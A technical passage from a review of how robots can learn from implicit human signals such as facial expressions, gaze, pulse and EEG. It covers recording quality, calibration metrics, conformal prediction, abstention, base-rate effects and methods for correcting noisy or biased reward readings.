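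An owner's heart rate may jump both when a robot knocks over a full wine glass and when it catches one that a guest has knocked over, but the first event deserves a low reward and the second a high one. The owner's pulse may stay level when the robot clears the whole table without incident. A system that treated arousal as disapproval would punish the catch, and one that treated it as approval would reward the spill. Arousal might still help set the size of a reward if another signal, such as a frown or an error-related potential, indicated whether the reward should be positive or negative.

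The measurements also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. Pupils widen during mental effort, but they also shrink in bright light, so a pupil recording partly tracks the brightness of whatever the person is looking at. Standing up raises the pulse, and a warm room makes people sweat.

Arousal is most useful as a reward where it usually has one cause. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), McDuff and Kapoor studied driving, where a strong bodily reaction often means danger. They measured people's pulses in a driving simulator and trained a network to predict the pulse response from the view of the road. When they added a reward based on the predicted response to a simulated car's ordinary reward, the car learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

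The researchers had decided in advance that the car should avoid situations that arouse people. This is sensible for near misses, but the same reward would discourage a fast bend that a passenger enjoys. Like predicted gaze, the predicted pulse is the same whoever is in the car. To learn from the current passenger, the car would have to measure that person's pulse and use another source, such as their face or a direct question, to determine whether a jump in pulse meant fear or delight.

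## How to tell whether a reading can be trusted

Extraction models make many mistakes, so a robot that learns from their output needs an estimate of how reliable each reading is. A confidence score is meant to provide that estimate, but "confidence" can refer to four different things, and one can be high while the others are low.

### Four things called confidence

Recording quality is how well the sensor captured the face, eyes or brain signal. Extraction confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its label is to be right, such as a 90% probability that the owner is frowning. Target confidence is the probability that the system has matched the reaction to the event that caused it. Finally, the owner is more or less certain of their own judgement. In each of these cases, only one thing goes wrong:

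| What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|
| Recording | The owner grimaces unmistakably when the robot hits the glass, but a guest is standing in front of the camera. |
| Label | The video is sharp and the owner is plainly reacting to the knock, but the tightened mouth could be a grimace or a suppressed laugh. |
| Target | The video is sharp and the model correctly detects a frown, but the owner is frowning at sunlight from the window. |
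| The person's judgement | The model correctly detects a frown at the way the robot stacks plates, but the owner isn't sure that the stacking is wrong. |

A poor recording should lower the extraction confidence too, but often it doesn't. A model can classify a blurred face wrongly with high confidence, so systems need to measure recording quality separately.

Target confidence can come from a model of reaction delays, such as the one in TAMER. In the wine glass example, 60% of delays fitted the knock. If 30% of the owner's frowns have nothing to do with the robot, the probability that this frown is about the knock is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, even if the model is certain that it is a frown. Metz and colleagues describe matching feedback to actions as a separate challenge. The calibration studies discussed below measure only confidence in labels, so a 95% score would apply to the frown and not to its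 cause.

People can rate their own certainty, but they use rating scales differently. In the image experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, participants on average rated their confidence as high for 28 of 60 choices and low for about 10, but one person chose "high" 59 times. Gaze switches give a rough indication of certainty without a rating.

### The quality of the recording

For faces, the simplest measures are the share of frames in which the software finds a face and its confidence that it has found one. Averages over a whole video can hide important gaps. If the software finds the face in 27 of 30 frames, its detection rate is 90%, but the three missing frames might contain a grimace.

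In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) therefore combined the average and lowest detection confidence with other measures, including facial landmark jitter, image sharpness, how much of the face is covered and how far the head has turned. They had no videos with quality ratings, so they damaged clean clips with blur, patches, low resolution and compression, and trained a model to estimate how severe the damage was. The model gave a damaged clip a worse score than a clean one about 93% of the time. Real problems, such as dim light in a kitchen at dusk, may be harder to detect than artificial ones.

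For gaze, the basic measure is angular error. If g is the true direction of gaze and ĝ is the estimate, the error is the angle between them:

α = arccos( g · ĝ / (‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖) )

To calculate the error in a gaze estimate, researchers need to know where the person is really looking, so they ask people to look at known points and assume that the error stays similar afterwards. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to the known point, and precision is how tightly they cluster, even if they cluster in the wrong place.

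In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested Chiasm, their own company's webcam tracker, on 505 people using their own computers. The average error was 2.39 cm just after calibration (about 2.3 degrees at a distance of 60 cm), 3.18 cm in a second test immediately afterwards, and 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. It is therefore optimistic to assume that error stays constant, even over a few minutes.

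They also tested WebGazer, the software that Chang and colleagues used to record people reading chatbot answers. Its average error was 4.51 cm, compared with 2.18 cm for an equally large sample of Chiasm users. An error that large spans several lines of text, which may help explain why gaze contributed so little in the chatbot study. A gaze trace can be steady and still be inaccurate. WebGazer's successive estimates were closer together than Chiasm's (0.79 cm apart compared with 1.26 cm), probably because it smooths them heavily.

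An eye tracker can lose little data and still be inaccurate. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a dataset of pathologists' eye movements, reports two experiments with laboratory-grade trackers. The experiment that lost less data (0.15% versus 0.31%) had the larger average error (1.88 degrees versus 1.07). Its developers note that the number and duration of fixations remain usable when their locations are unreliable. For example, a system could still tell that someone's eyes rested on something for two seconds without being sure what.

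*What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, a review of 40 studies by Lau and Kasneci (2026), found that webcam gaze estimates are typically off by 3 to 4.5 degrees and tend to cluster near the centre of the screen. They can also lag behind those of infrared trackers by about 300 milliseconds. If unnoticed, a lag of that length could link a reaction to the wrong event, so poor recording quality can lower target confidence too.

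Average error also depends on where people look. In *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of gaze model on 52 people, using an ordinary camera on a robot arm. The best model was off by about 5 degrees when people looked at the camera, 6.9 degrees when they looked at the far side of a table, and 15.0 degrees when they looked at objects on the side nearest them. Every model did badly on the near side, because the eyelids cover much of the eye when someone looks steeply down. At a distance of 60 cm, an error of 15 degrees is about 16 cm, which is enough to confuse a wine glass with the plate beside it.

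Some gaze models estimate their error for each reading. *GazeAgent* (2026), a study of smart glasses, describes a model from Meta that outputs a gaze direction with lower and upper bounds. If the range covers only a glass, a robot can treat the glass as the target, and if it also covers a plate, the robot can leave the target undecided. The system in *Multi-view Gaze Target Estimation* (2025) uses such estimates to choose between two cameras. Readings with higher predicted uncertainty tended to have larger errors.

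EEG recordings need checks for signals that don't come from the brain. In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, Kim, Ko and Lee (2025) used extra electrodes to record eye movements, then subtracted their estimated contribution from each scalp signal. When necessary, they also split the recording into independent components and removed those produced by eyes or muscles. Researchers also commonly discard any segment in which the voltage swings by more than about 100 microvolts, since the brain's own signals at the scalp are usually much smaller. For pulse recordings, software can check the intervals between beats. If a wrist sensor records intervals of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 seconds, the short one probably comes from a hand movement.

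### How a model estimates its own confidence

A classifier first calculates a raw score for each label. It then converts the scores z into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the scores are 2.0 for a frown, 0.5 for a neutral face and −1.0 for a smile, the probabilities are about 79%, 17% and 4%. The system usually takes the highest probability as its extraction confidence.

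A model's confidence can be low for two reasons, as Inoshita and Ueno (2026) point out in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. The expression may be ambiguous, so that people would disagree about it too, or the image may be unlike anything in the training data. A robot should treat an ambiguous half-smile as possible evidence of either approval or disapproval, but it should probably ignore a face the model can't interpret because of glare.

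An ensemble can help to separate the two. The developer trains several models on the same task, starting from different random settings, and averages their probabilities. Suppose four models must choose between a smile and a frown. If each gives 50% to both, they agree that the face is ambiguous. If two give 95% to the smile and two give 95% to the frown, the average is again 50%, but the models disagree, which suggests that their training didn't prepare them for this image. The calculation uses entropy, H, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

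disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

In bits, this is 1 − 1 = 0 for the ambiguous face and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 for the unfamiliar one.

Inoshita and Ueno trained five models on face images that ten people had each labelled. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions tended to be higher for images on which the human raters disagreed more (a correlation of 0.66). Disagreement between the models was better at detecting damaged images. It was higher for a badly damaged image than for a clean one 69.9% of the time, while a single model's confidence distinguished the two correctly 66.3% of the time. That is a modest gain for five times the computation.

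Disagreement within the ensemble was much less useful on a second collection of ordinary face photographs. Accuracy fell from about 85% to 71%, but disagreement separated the new images from the old ones only 53.8% of the time, which is close to chance. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because the new photographs were quite similar to the old ones, so disagreement shouldn't have risen much. Differences in how the two collections define emotions may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But for a robot with a new owner, a 14-point drop with hardly any warning would be a serious failure.

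Dropout sampling is an alternative that takes less computation. The developer trains one neural network and runs it many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of its units each time. If the network puts the probability of a frown at 80% in nearly every run, the reading is stable. If the probability varies between 30% and 95%, small changes to the network alter the result, so the reading deserves less trust.

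### Checking confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all readings with confidence p, a share p should be correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A single reading is either right or wrong, so researchers check calibration on groups. They sort readings into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of readings in each bin:

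ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 50 readings a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

The average doesn't show that all of the error comes from the confident readings, the ones a robot would be most likely to act on. A related measure, the maximum calibration error, is the error in the worst bin alone, here 0.20.

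A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. The model in this example is right 65% of the time overall. If it gave every reading a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which readings to reject. The Brier score takes both problems into account. With p as the confidence in a reading and y as 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

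A lower score is better. The original model scores 0.245, and giving every reading a confidence of 0.65 scores 0.2275. If the model gave 0.7 to the first group and 0.6 to the second, it would score 0.225, the best of the three, because its confidence would match its accuracy on average and help slightly in telling which readings are more likely to be right.

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before converting them into probabilities:

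p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples, preferably ones the model wasn't trained on. The labels stay in the same order of probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

With two possible labels, a T of 2.6 would turn the 0.9 in the example into 0.70, which matches the accuracy of those readings. It would also turn 0.6 into 0.54, although 60% of those readings are right. ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.03, but a single T can't correct both groups exactly. *GRAFT-EEG* (2026) also had mixed results when it applied temperature scaling to an EEG decoder on five datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.047 and accuracy didn't change, but calibration got worse on two of the datasets.

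Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, compared six EEG decoders that identify which movement a person is imagining. The neural networks were generally more accurate than the simpler decoders but also overconfident. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) tested four decoders for controlling robots. These tasks differ from detecting approval, but they show how well confidence works for the same kinds of signal:

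| Study and model | Signal | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, four public models | Faces on video | 69–76% | 0.09–0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues, their own model | Faces on video | 72% | 0.036 |
| Inoshita and Ueno, one model, badly damaged images | Faces in photographs | 61% | 0.27 |
| Inoshita and Ueno, ensemble, new collection | Faces in photographs | 71% | 0.15 |
| Kim and colleagues, 32 networks | EEG during speech | 71% | 0.026 |
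| Suurmeijer and colleagues, six decoders on four datasets | EEG during imagined movement | 51–84% | 0.07–0.28 |
| *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants*, four decoders | EEG for robot control | 27–46% | 0.22–0.41 |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the studies use different data and different numbers of bins. Still, several of these models have an ECE of 0.2 or more, which means their confidence and accuracy differ by at least 20 percentage points on average.

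The studies report conflicting results for ensembles. Kim and colleagues reduced ECE from 0.068 with a single standard network to 0.026 with 32 networks, whereas the five-network ensemble that Suurmeijer and colleagues tested had a higher ECE than a single network on all four datasets. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network on separate calibration data, while Suurmeijer and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to other decoders. An ensemble's calibration therefore still needs to be checked.

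Calibration is worst where people disagree. Most models of facial expression learn only the majority label, so a clip that all ten raters called angry gets the same label as one with six votes for anger and two each for fear and disgust. The public models that Wang and colleagues tested were well calibrated on clips with clear agreement, but their ECE reached 0.28 on the most disputed ones. The researchers' own model, trained on the ten individual votes, had an ECE of 0.07 on the most disputed clips. Polite smiles and half-suppressed grimaces are probably closer to the disputed clips than to the clear ones.

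Emotion models can also be well calibrated at some confidence levels and not at others. On face images, the confidence of *UEmo-D1* (2026) matched its accuracy fairly well when confidence was 50% or higher, but less well below that. On some other kinds of data, it was overconfident at many confidence levels.

### Prediction sets and refusing to answer

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. In the version that *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) describes, the developer sets aside some labelled examples and calculates for each one how badly the model did:

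s = 1 − p(correct label)

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the developer sorts these values and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the set for a new reading includes every label with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives a face 79% for a frown, 17% for neutral and 4% for a smile, the set is {frown}. If it gives 45% for a frown, 40% for a smile and 15% for neutral, the set is {frown, smile}, so the robot shouldn't treat the face as a sign of disapproval.

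The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. But the new readings must be exchangeable with the set-aside examples, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains. Roughly, this means that if the old and new readings were shuffled together, there should be no statistical way to tell them apart. A new owner with an unusually still face breaks this condition if all the examples came from other people.

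Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over everyone. The sets could contain the right label 95% of the time for most people and 50% for one in nine, and the average would still be 90%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of retinal screening, makes the same point about individual patients. In its tests, conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target in cases where sets based on the raw probabilities had contained the right answer less than 38% of the time. Conformal prediction didn't correct the probabilities, so a system that uses them as rewards gains nothing from it.

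A system can also withhold a reading when its confidence is low. Kim and colleagues used EEG to decode which of 12 words someone was speaking, or whether they were resting. The 32 networks were right 70.9% of the time when they answered every time, and 87.0% when they answered only the half of cases with the lowest entropy. Suurmeijer and colleagues raised the accuracy of one decoder on one dataset from under 60% to over 80% by rejecting 70% of the readings. Out of 100 readings, that leaves 30, of which at least 24 are right, while keeping all 100 gives about 58 right. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong reading would do.

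Abstention requires confidence scores that rank readings by how likely they are to be correct, but the scores don't always have to be calibrated. A developer who wants to keep the best half of the readings can use an overconfident model if it ranks them well. A rule such as "act only above 80%" does need calibration, because it works as intended only if readings scored at 80% are correct about 80% of the time.

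Wang and colleagues' system decides whether to refuse a clip by combining the recording quality, the predicted disagreement among human raters, the strength of the model's evidence and whether its answer changes when it uses different parts of the clip. When it answered 80% of clips, 19.4% of the answers were wrong, compared with 21.5% when it relied on ordinary class probabilities. It was less successful with expressions outside its seven categories. It refused 41% of clips showing four such emotions and mislabeled the other 59%.

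### When errors are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of a robot's errors (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 80% of the correct actions (its specificity). If 10% of the robot's actions are errors, 1,000 actions include 100 errors and 900 correct actions. The detector catches 80 of the errors and raises 180 false alarms, so only 80 of its 260 alarms, or about 31%, are right.

In general, with π as the share of actions that are errors,

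P(error | alarm) = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

| Share of actions that are errors | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% |

Balanced accuracy is 80% in every row because it gives errors and correct actions equal weight, however rare the errors are, so you can't tell from it how many alarms will be right. In the table, as the robot improves, alarms become less trustworthy and the absence of an alarm becomes more trustworthy, although the detector hasn't changed. With 10% errors, 720 of the 740 actions without an alarm are correct, or about 97%.

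Calibration suffers in the same way. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of good and bad events. Santaniello and colleagues, for instance, discarded some of their fNIRS recordings to balance the levels of performance. A detector trained like this may be perfectly calibrated in the laboratory and badly overconfident in a kitchen. If the error rate is known and reactions to each kind of event stay the same, the developer can correct for this by converting the probability into odds:

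odds in use = odds from the model × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] / [π_training / (1 − π_training)]

A confidence of 80% that the robot has made an error is odds of 4 to 1. If errors make up 50% of cases in training but only 10% in use, those odds should be multiplied by 1/9, which gives 4 to 9, or a confidence of 31%. This correction requires the error rate in use, which is probably unknown for a robot that relies on human reactions to find its errors.

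### New people, rooms and cultures

A model's confidence depends on the same learned patterns as its labels. When a new person's frown resembles the smiles in the training data, the model labels it a smile, and nothing in those patterns lowers its confidence.

Testing therefore has to hold out whole people. If recordings of the same person appear in both training and test data, a model can do well by recognising the person. For example, if the robot made most of its errors in front of a woman in a green jumper, the model might learn to associate the jumper with errors. It would then be accurate and well calibrated in the test but fail with a new owner. The temperature and any conformal threshold also need to be set using examples from people outside the training data, or they will only correct the model's confidence for people it was trained on. Since frames from one person resemble each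 other, 10,000 frames from five people should count as five people when researchers calculate how precise a result is.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters for faces. The standard test for their film clips allows the same actors and films in both training and test data. When they separated the actors, one public model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.6% and its ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.134. Separating the films as far as possible changed these figures to 69.9% and 0.146. All the other models got worse too. The changes are modest, but the film clips already include many actors, and acted expressions are probably clearer than an owner's.

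Brain signals vary more from person to person. Santaniello and colleagues trained models to estimate from fNIRS how far a program's actions departed from good ones. The models explained about 80% of the variation for people in the training data. For new people, adding some of their own data helped noticeably in only one task, where the share explained rose from 1% to 23%. The low ECE of Kim and colleagues' decoder and the calibration results of Suurmeijer and colleagues come from tests on the same people as in training, so they don't show whether the confidence would be as reliable for someone new.

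Lighting also affects accuracy. In the study by Sezer and colleagues, one gaze model had an average error of 14.7 degrees in dim light and 17.8 in bright light. The same kind of model stayed between 10.2 and 12.2 degrees when trained on a larger set of images with a wide range of head positions and 16 lighting conditions. That set contained fewer people, so the variety of positions and lighting probably mattered more than the number of faces. Calibrating a tracker for one person also helps, but most of the benefit can be lost during use. In the smart-glasses study, a disturbance raised the median error by 1.57 degrees for users who had completed a calibration and by only 0.27 for a general model without one, which left the calibrated version hardly more accurate than the general one.

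The evidence on demographic groups is mixed. In Belopolsky and Perdreau's webcam study, the average error was 0.30 cm larger for men than for women. Glasses increased the error in every test, and people whose eyes were more open had smaller errors. Age, region of residence and the brightness of the face on camera made no reliable difference. These last results are encouraging, but region isn't the same as ethnicity, and brightness depends on lighting as well as skin colour. The study also ended the session if the tracker failed to start, so any group for which the tracker often failed would be underrepresented in the results.

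Small differences in accuracy between groups can become large differences in calibration, and an overall figure can hide them. Suppose a model gives every reading 80% confidence. It is right for 85% of readings from a group that supplies four fifths of the data, and for 60% of readings from everyone else. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the model is overconfident by 20 points for the smaller group. Developers can find this only by measuring calibration separately for each group, with enough people in each.

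People learn when to show displeasure and when to cover it with a smile, and these customs vary between cultures. Even with better cameras, a model trained in one place could misread such smiles elsewhere with high confidence. If the people who labelled the test videos share the customs of the people in the training data, the test won't reveal the mistake, because the labels will contain it too.

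### Sure of the smile, wrong about its meaning

A perfectly calibrated expression model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, but "right" means that it matches the label. In the two studies of facial expressions, the labels came from people who looked at pictures or clips and voted on the emotion. The model's confidence is therefore an estimate of how observers would describe a face, and a robot wants to know whether its owner approves. The two are connected by another probability:

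P(approves | video) = Σ P(approves | expression) × P(expression | video)

Suppose the model assigns a 98% probability to the owner smiling. If this owner approves 55% of the time when they smile at the robot and 45% of the time when they don't, the probability of approval is 0.98 × 0.55 + 0.02 × 0.45, or about 55%. Raising the model's confidence from 98% to 100% would change that probability by only a fifth of a percentage point. In the Robotaxi experiment, people smiled often at both gains and losses, so even a perfect smile detector would have been little help in telling whether the bus had picked up a passenger or hit a parked car.

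## Learning from readings that may be wrong

A learning system can take extraction confidence into account by making unsure readings count for less. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, do this with one subtraction. Their EEG decoder outputs p, the probability that the person noticed an error, and each movement of the robot earns

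r = 0.5 − p

If p is 0.1, the reward is +0.4. If p is 0.9, it is −0.4, and if p is 0.5, so that the decoder can't tell, the reward is zero. The robot also receives an ordinary task reward, and a weight α sets how much the brain signal adds to it:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

### Turning a probability into a reward

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. As in the earlier experiment with a simulated arm, the task reward was sparse and the brain signals came from stored recordings of 12 people, so nobody watched this arm learn. Training lasted 250,000 steps.

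| Weight α | Tasks completed | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signals | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Success rates varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the training five times for each of the 12 people with α at 0.3, and for nearly all of them the arm learned faster than without brain signals.

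They attribute the poor result at 0.5 to amplified decoder noise, which made the arm too cautious. The timing of the rewards may also have contributed. The reward for success comes only once, but the decoded reward arrives at every step, so with a large α an arm could collect more reward by hovering without doing anything objectionable than by finishing the task.

Kim's (2025) master's thesis on the earlier experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used 1 − p instead. Under that rule, a completely uncertain reading earns 0.5, so long attempts collect more reward than short ones even if the decoder has learned nothing. Of the three weights in the thesis, the highest, 0.7, worked best. A developer therefore can't assume that a good weight for one set-up will suit another.

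The subtraction has a justification in probability. Suppose a good movement deserves +1 and an error −1. Given p, the expected reward is

(1 − p)(+1) + p(−1) = 1 − 2p = 2(0.5 − p)

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the rule that Kim and colleagues use. But the equation holds only if the decoder is calibrated. If only 70% of the movements with p = 0.9 are errors, the reward should be −0.2, and the rule doubles the penalty. If the decoder is equally overconfident for all movements and people, the effect is much like that of a larger α, and the developer can correct for it by lowering α. Overconfidence does more harm when it affects only some movements or people.

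A change in how often errors occur can even reverse the sign of the reward. In the earlier example, the detector trained on balanced data gave a confidence of 80% when it should have given 31% in use. The rule would turn the 80% into a reward of −0.3, when the correct reward is about +0.19.

### When errors only slow learning down

Suppose each movement deserves a reward r of +1 or −1, and the extraction model reverses the sign with probability e, whatever the movement. The average reward the robot receives for a movement that deserves r is

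(1 − e)r + e(−r) = (1 − 2e)r

Every action's average shrinks by the same factor, and so does the gap between any two actions. If action A is good 90% of the time and action B 80%, their true averages are 0.8 and 0.6. With e = 0.2, the robot receives averages of 0.48 and 0.36, so A still has the higher average. At e = 0.5 both averages are zero, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

When the error rate e is below 0.5, wrong readings only slow learning. They narrow the gap between the average rewards for A and B and make individual rewards vary more. To tell A from B with the same certainty, the robot needs about 4.6 times as many reactions at e = 0.2 as it would with error-free readings, and about 49 times as many at e = 0.4.

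Real decoders usually make one kind of error more often than the other. If u is the share of good outcomes that the model reads as bad, and v the share of bad outcomes that it reads as good, then

average received = (v − u) + (1 − u − v) × true average

The ranking does not change as long as 1 − u − v is above zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) call this quantity J in *Rate or Fate?*. The EEG decoder of Xu and colleagues, which classified 70% of correct moves and 73% of wrong ones correctly, has a J of 0.43. Rad and colleagues analysed the training of language models with faulty rewards and predicted that when J is positive, its size affects only the speed of learning, while a negative J makes the model steadily worse. They then corrupted the rewards of a language model that was learning to write Python programs. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was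 negative.

Results are less consistent in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers that reward language models for correct answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but they also lowered final accuracy when the training budget was fixed. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with none reversed. Another collapsed when 30% were reversed, which corresponds to a J of 0.4. These checkers graded mathematics and code, so models that learn from facial expressions or brain signals may tolerate different error rates.

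### How the worse action can win

The derivation assumes the error rates are the same for every action. Suppose the robot can carry glasses past the window (action A) or round the other side of the table (action B). As before, A goes well 90% of the time and B 80%. But sunlight reflected off the glasses near the window makes the owner squint, and the extraction model mistakes the squint for a grimace in 30% of A's good outcomes. It makes no other mistakes.

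| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | 90% | 80% |
| Outcomes read as good | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 80% |
| Outcomes read as bad | 37% | 20% |
| True average reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average reward received | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The robot picks B, the worse action, even though the model is right 86.5% of the time if the robot tries both actions equally often. That accuracy is higher than that of most extraction models described so far. More data will only make the robot more certain that B is better. B overtakes A once squints cause the model to misread more than 11% of A's good outcomes.

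In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors of this kind on simulated walking and running robots. A program labelled pairs of movements, and they reversed some of the labels, either at random or according to features of the pair, such as how similar the two movements were. They trained the robots with RIME, a method designed to filter out random labelling errors. With 10% of labels wrong, the robots performed worse on average with feature-dependent errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons.

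At higher error rates, the results depended on which pairs had the wrong labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, the walking robot scored about 360 when the errors fell mostly on similar movements, and 120 when they were random. Confusing two nearly equal movements does little damage. But when errors also fell on pairs the reward model was unsure about, a running robot scored almost nothing, compared with 309 for random errors. In many cases, algorithms with no filter did better than RIME.

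### Weighting and filtering

Giving low-confidence readings less weight, or dropping them, helps only if wrong readings tend to have low confidence. In the window example they may not, because a squint can look just like a grimace.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to preference pairs whose labels seem unreliable. Compared with ordinary DPO, it lowered the relative error of the estimated preferences by 0.25 when labels were wrong at random, but by only 0.14 when the labeling errors depended on features of the pair.

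A system can also check each reading against what it has learned so far. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict which movements of a simulated arm a person would approve of. When a reading matched a confident prediction, the system copied it into a second store and trained on it again. In tests with simulated feedback, the second store was 80% accurate when the readings as a whole were 60% accurate, and 88% when they were 70%. The method works because random errors are less consistent than correct readings. It would not filter out a consistent error, such as one caused by a person squinting every time the robot passes the window, because the network would learn to predict it.

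### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows u and v, the system can undo their effect on the average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each reward with a corrected one. For rewards of +1 and −1, their formula becomes

- for a reading of "good": (1 + u − v) / (1 − u − v)
- for a reading of "bad": −(1 − u + v) / (1 − u − v)

For action A, u is 0.3 and v is 0, so a good reading counts as 1.86 and a bad one as −1. The average is 0.63 × 1.86 − 0.37 = 0.80, A's true average.

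This works only because the correction uses A's own error rate. A single correction for all actions would stretch and shift every average in the same way, so B would stay ahead whatever rates the developer entered. Wang, Liu and Li assume that error rates don't depend on the situation or the action. Their method for estimating the rates from repeated observations requires that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same reward. A household robot would probably need a session with staged successes and failures to measure the error rates for each kind of action.

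The correction also makes individual rewards larger and more variable. The researchers' upper bound on the data needed grows with 1/J², where J = 1 − u − v, so the method becomes useless as J approaches zero.

Preference pairs allow a similar correction. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that a fraction ε of the labels are reversed at random. If L(A, B) is the ordinary DPO loss when the label favours A, the corrected loss is

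[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. Suppose the person really prefers A. The label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, and averaging the corrected loss over the two cases gives

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(A, B) / (1 − 2ε) = L(A, B)

The L(B, A) terms cancel, and the result is the loss for a correct label. The formula assumes that ε is known, below 0.5 and the same for all pairs. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by trying several values and checking the results on held-out data. Their bound on the remaining error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε).

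With calibrated confidence, each pair could have its own ε. If the developer also leaves out the division, each pair counts on average in proportion to 1 − 2ε. A label that is 95% likely to be right then has a weight of 0.9, and one that is 55% likely has a weight of 0.1. Chang and colleagues used a form of robust DPO with their confidence scores.

### Repeating, combining and asking

Several weak readings of the same thing can be combined into a more reliable one. If each reading is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. The update that Cui and colleagues used in Robotaxi also relies on repetition. But if the sun is in the owner's eyes for all nine readings, they may all be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth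 only about two independent votes.

Two models are less likely to be wrong at the same time if they read different kinds of signal. Suppose a face model gives a 70% probability that the owner disapproves, an EEG decoder gives 80%, and disapproval and approval were equally likely beforehand. If the models' errors are independent, their odds multiply to give 7/3 × 4/1 = 28/3, which is a probability of about 90%.

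A system can also estimate how reliable each signal is during use. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior*, built an assistant for a game in which players wearing a headset shoot enemy ships and spare friendly ones. The assistant has two sources of evidence about each ship: whether the player shot at it, and an EEG decoder's estimate of whether the player recognised it as an enemy. It first estimates which ships are enemies, measures how well each source agrees with those estimates, then revises them, giving more weight to the more reliable source. It repeats these steps throughout the game and needs no labels beyond those used to calibrate the EEG decoder.

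When the enemies' appearance changed without warning, the assistant's guidance recovered 1.27 times as fast with brain responses and shots as with shots alone, or 14.7 seconds sooner on average. A player who recognises an enemy but has no time to shoot still produces a brain response. However, agreement between the two sources is weak evidence that they are reliable if the same distraction misleads both.

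When the evidence remains unclear, the robot can ask for an explicit rating. Asking only about low-confidence readings limits interruptions, but it would not catch the misread squint if the model labeled it a grimace with high confidence. The robot should therefore also ask about a few high-confidence readings chosen at random. In 100 trips past the window, the model would report 37 failures, of which 27 were really successes. If the robot asked about ten of the 37, about seven answers would contradict the model, enough to reveal the problem and start estimating A's error rate.

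### Whose reactions get dropped

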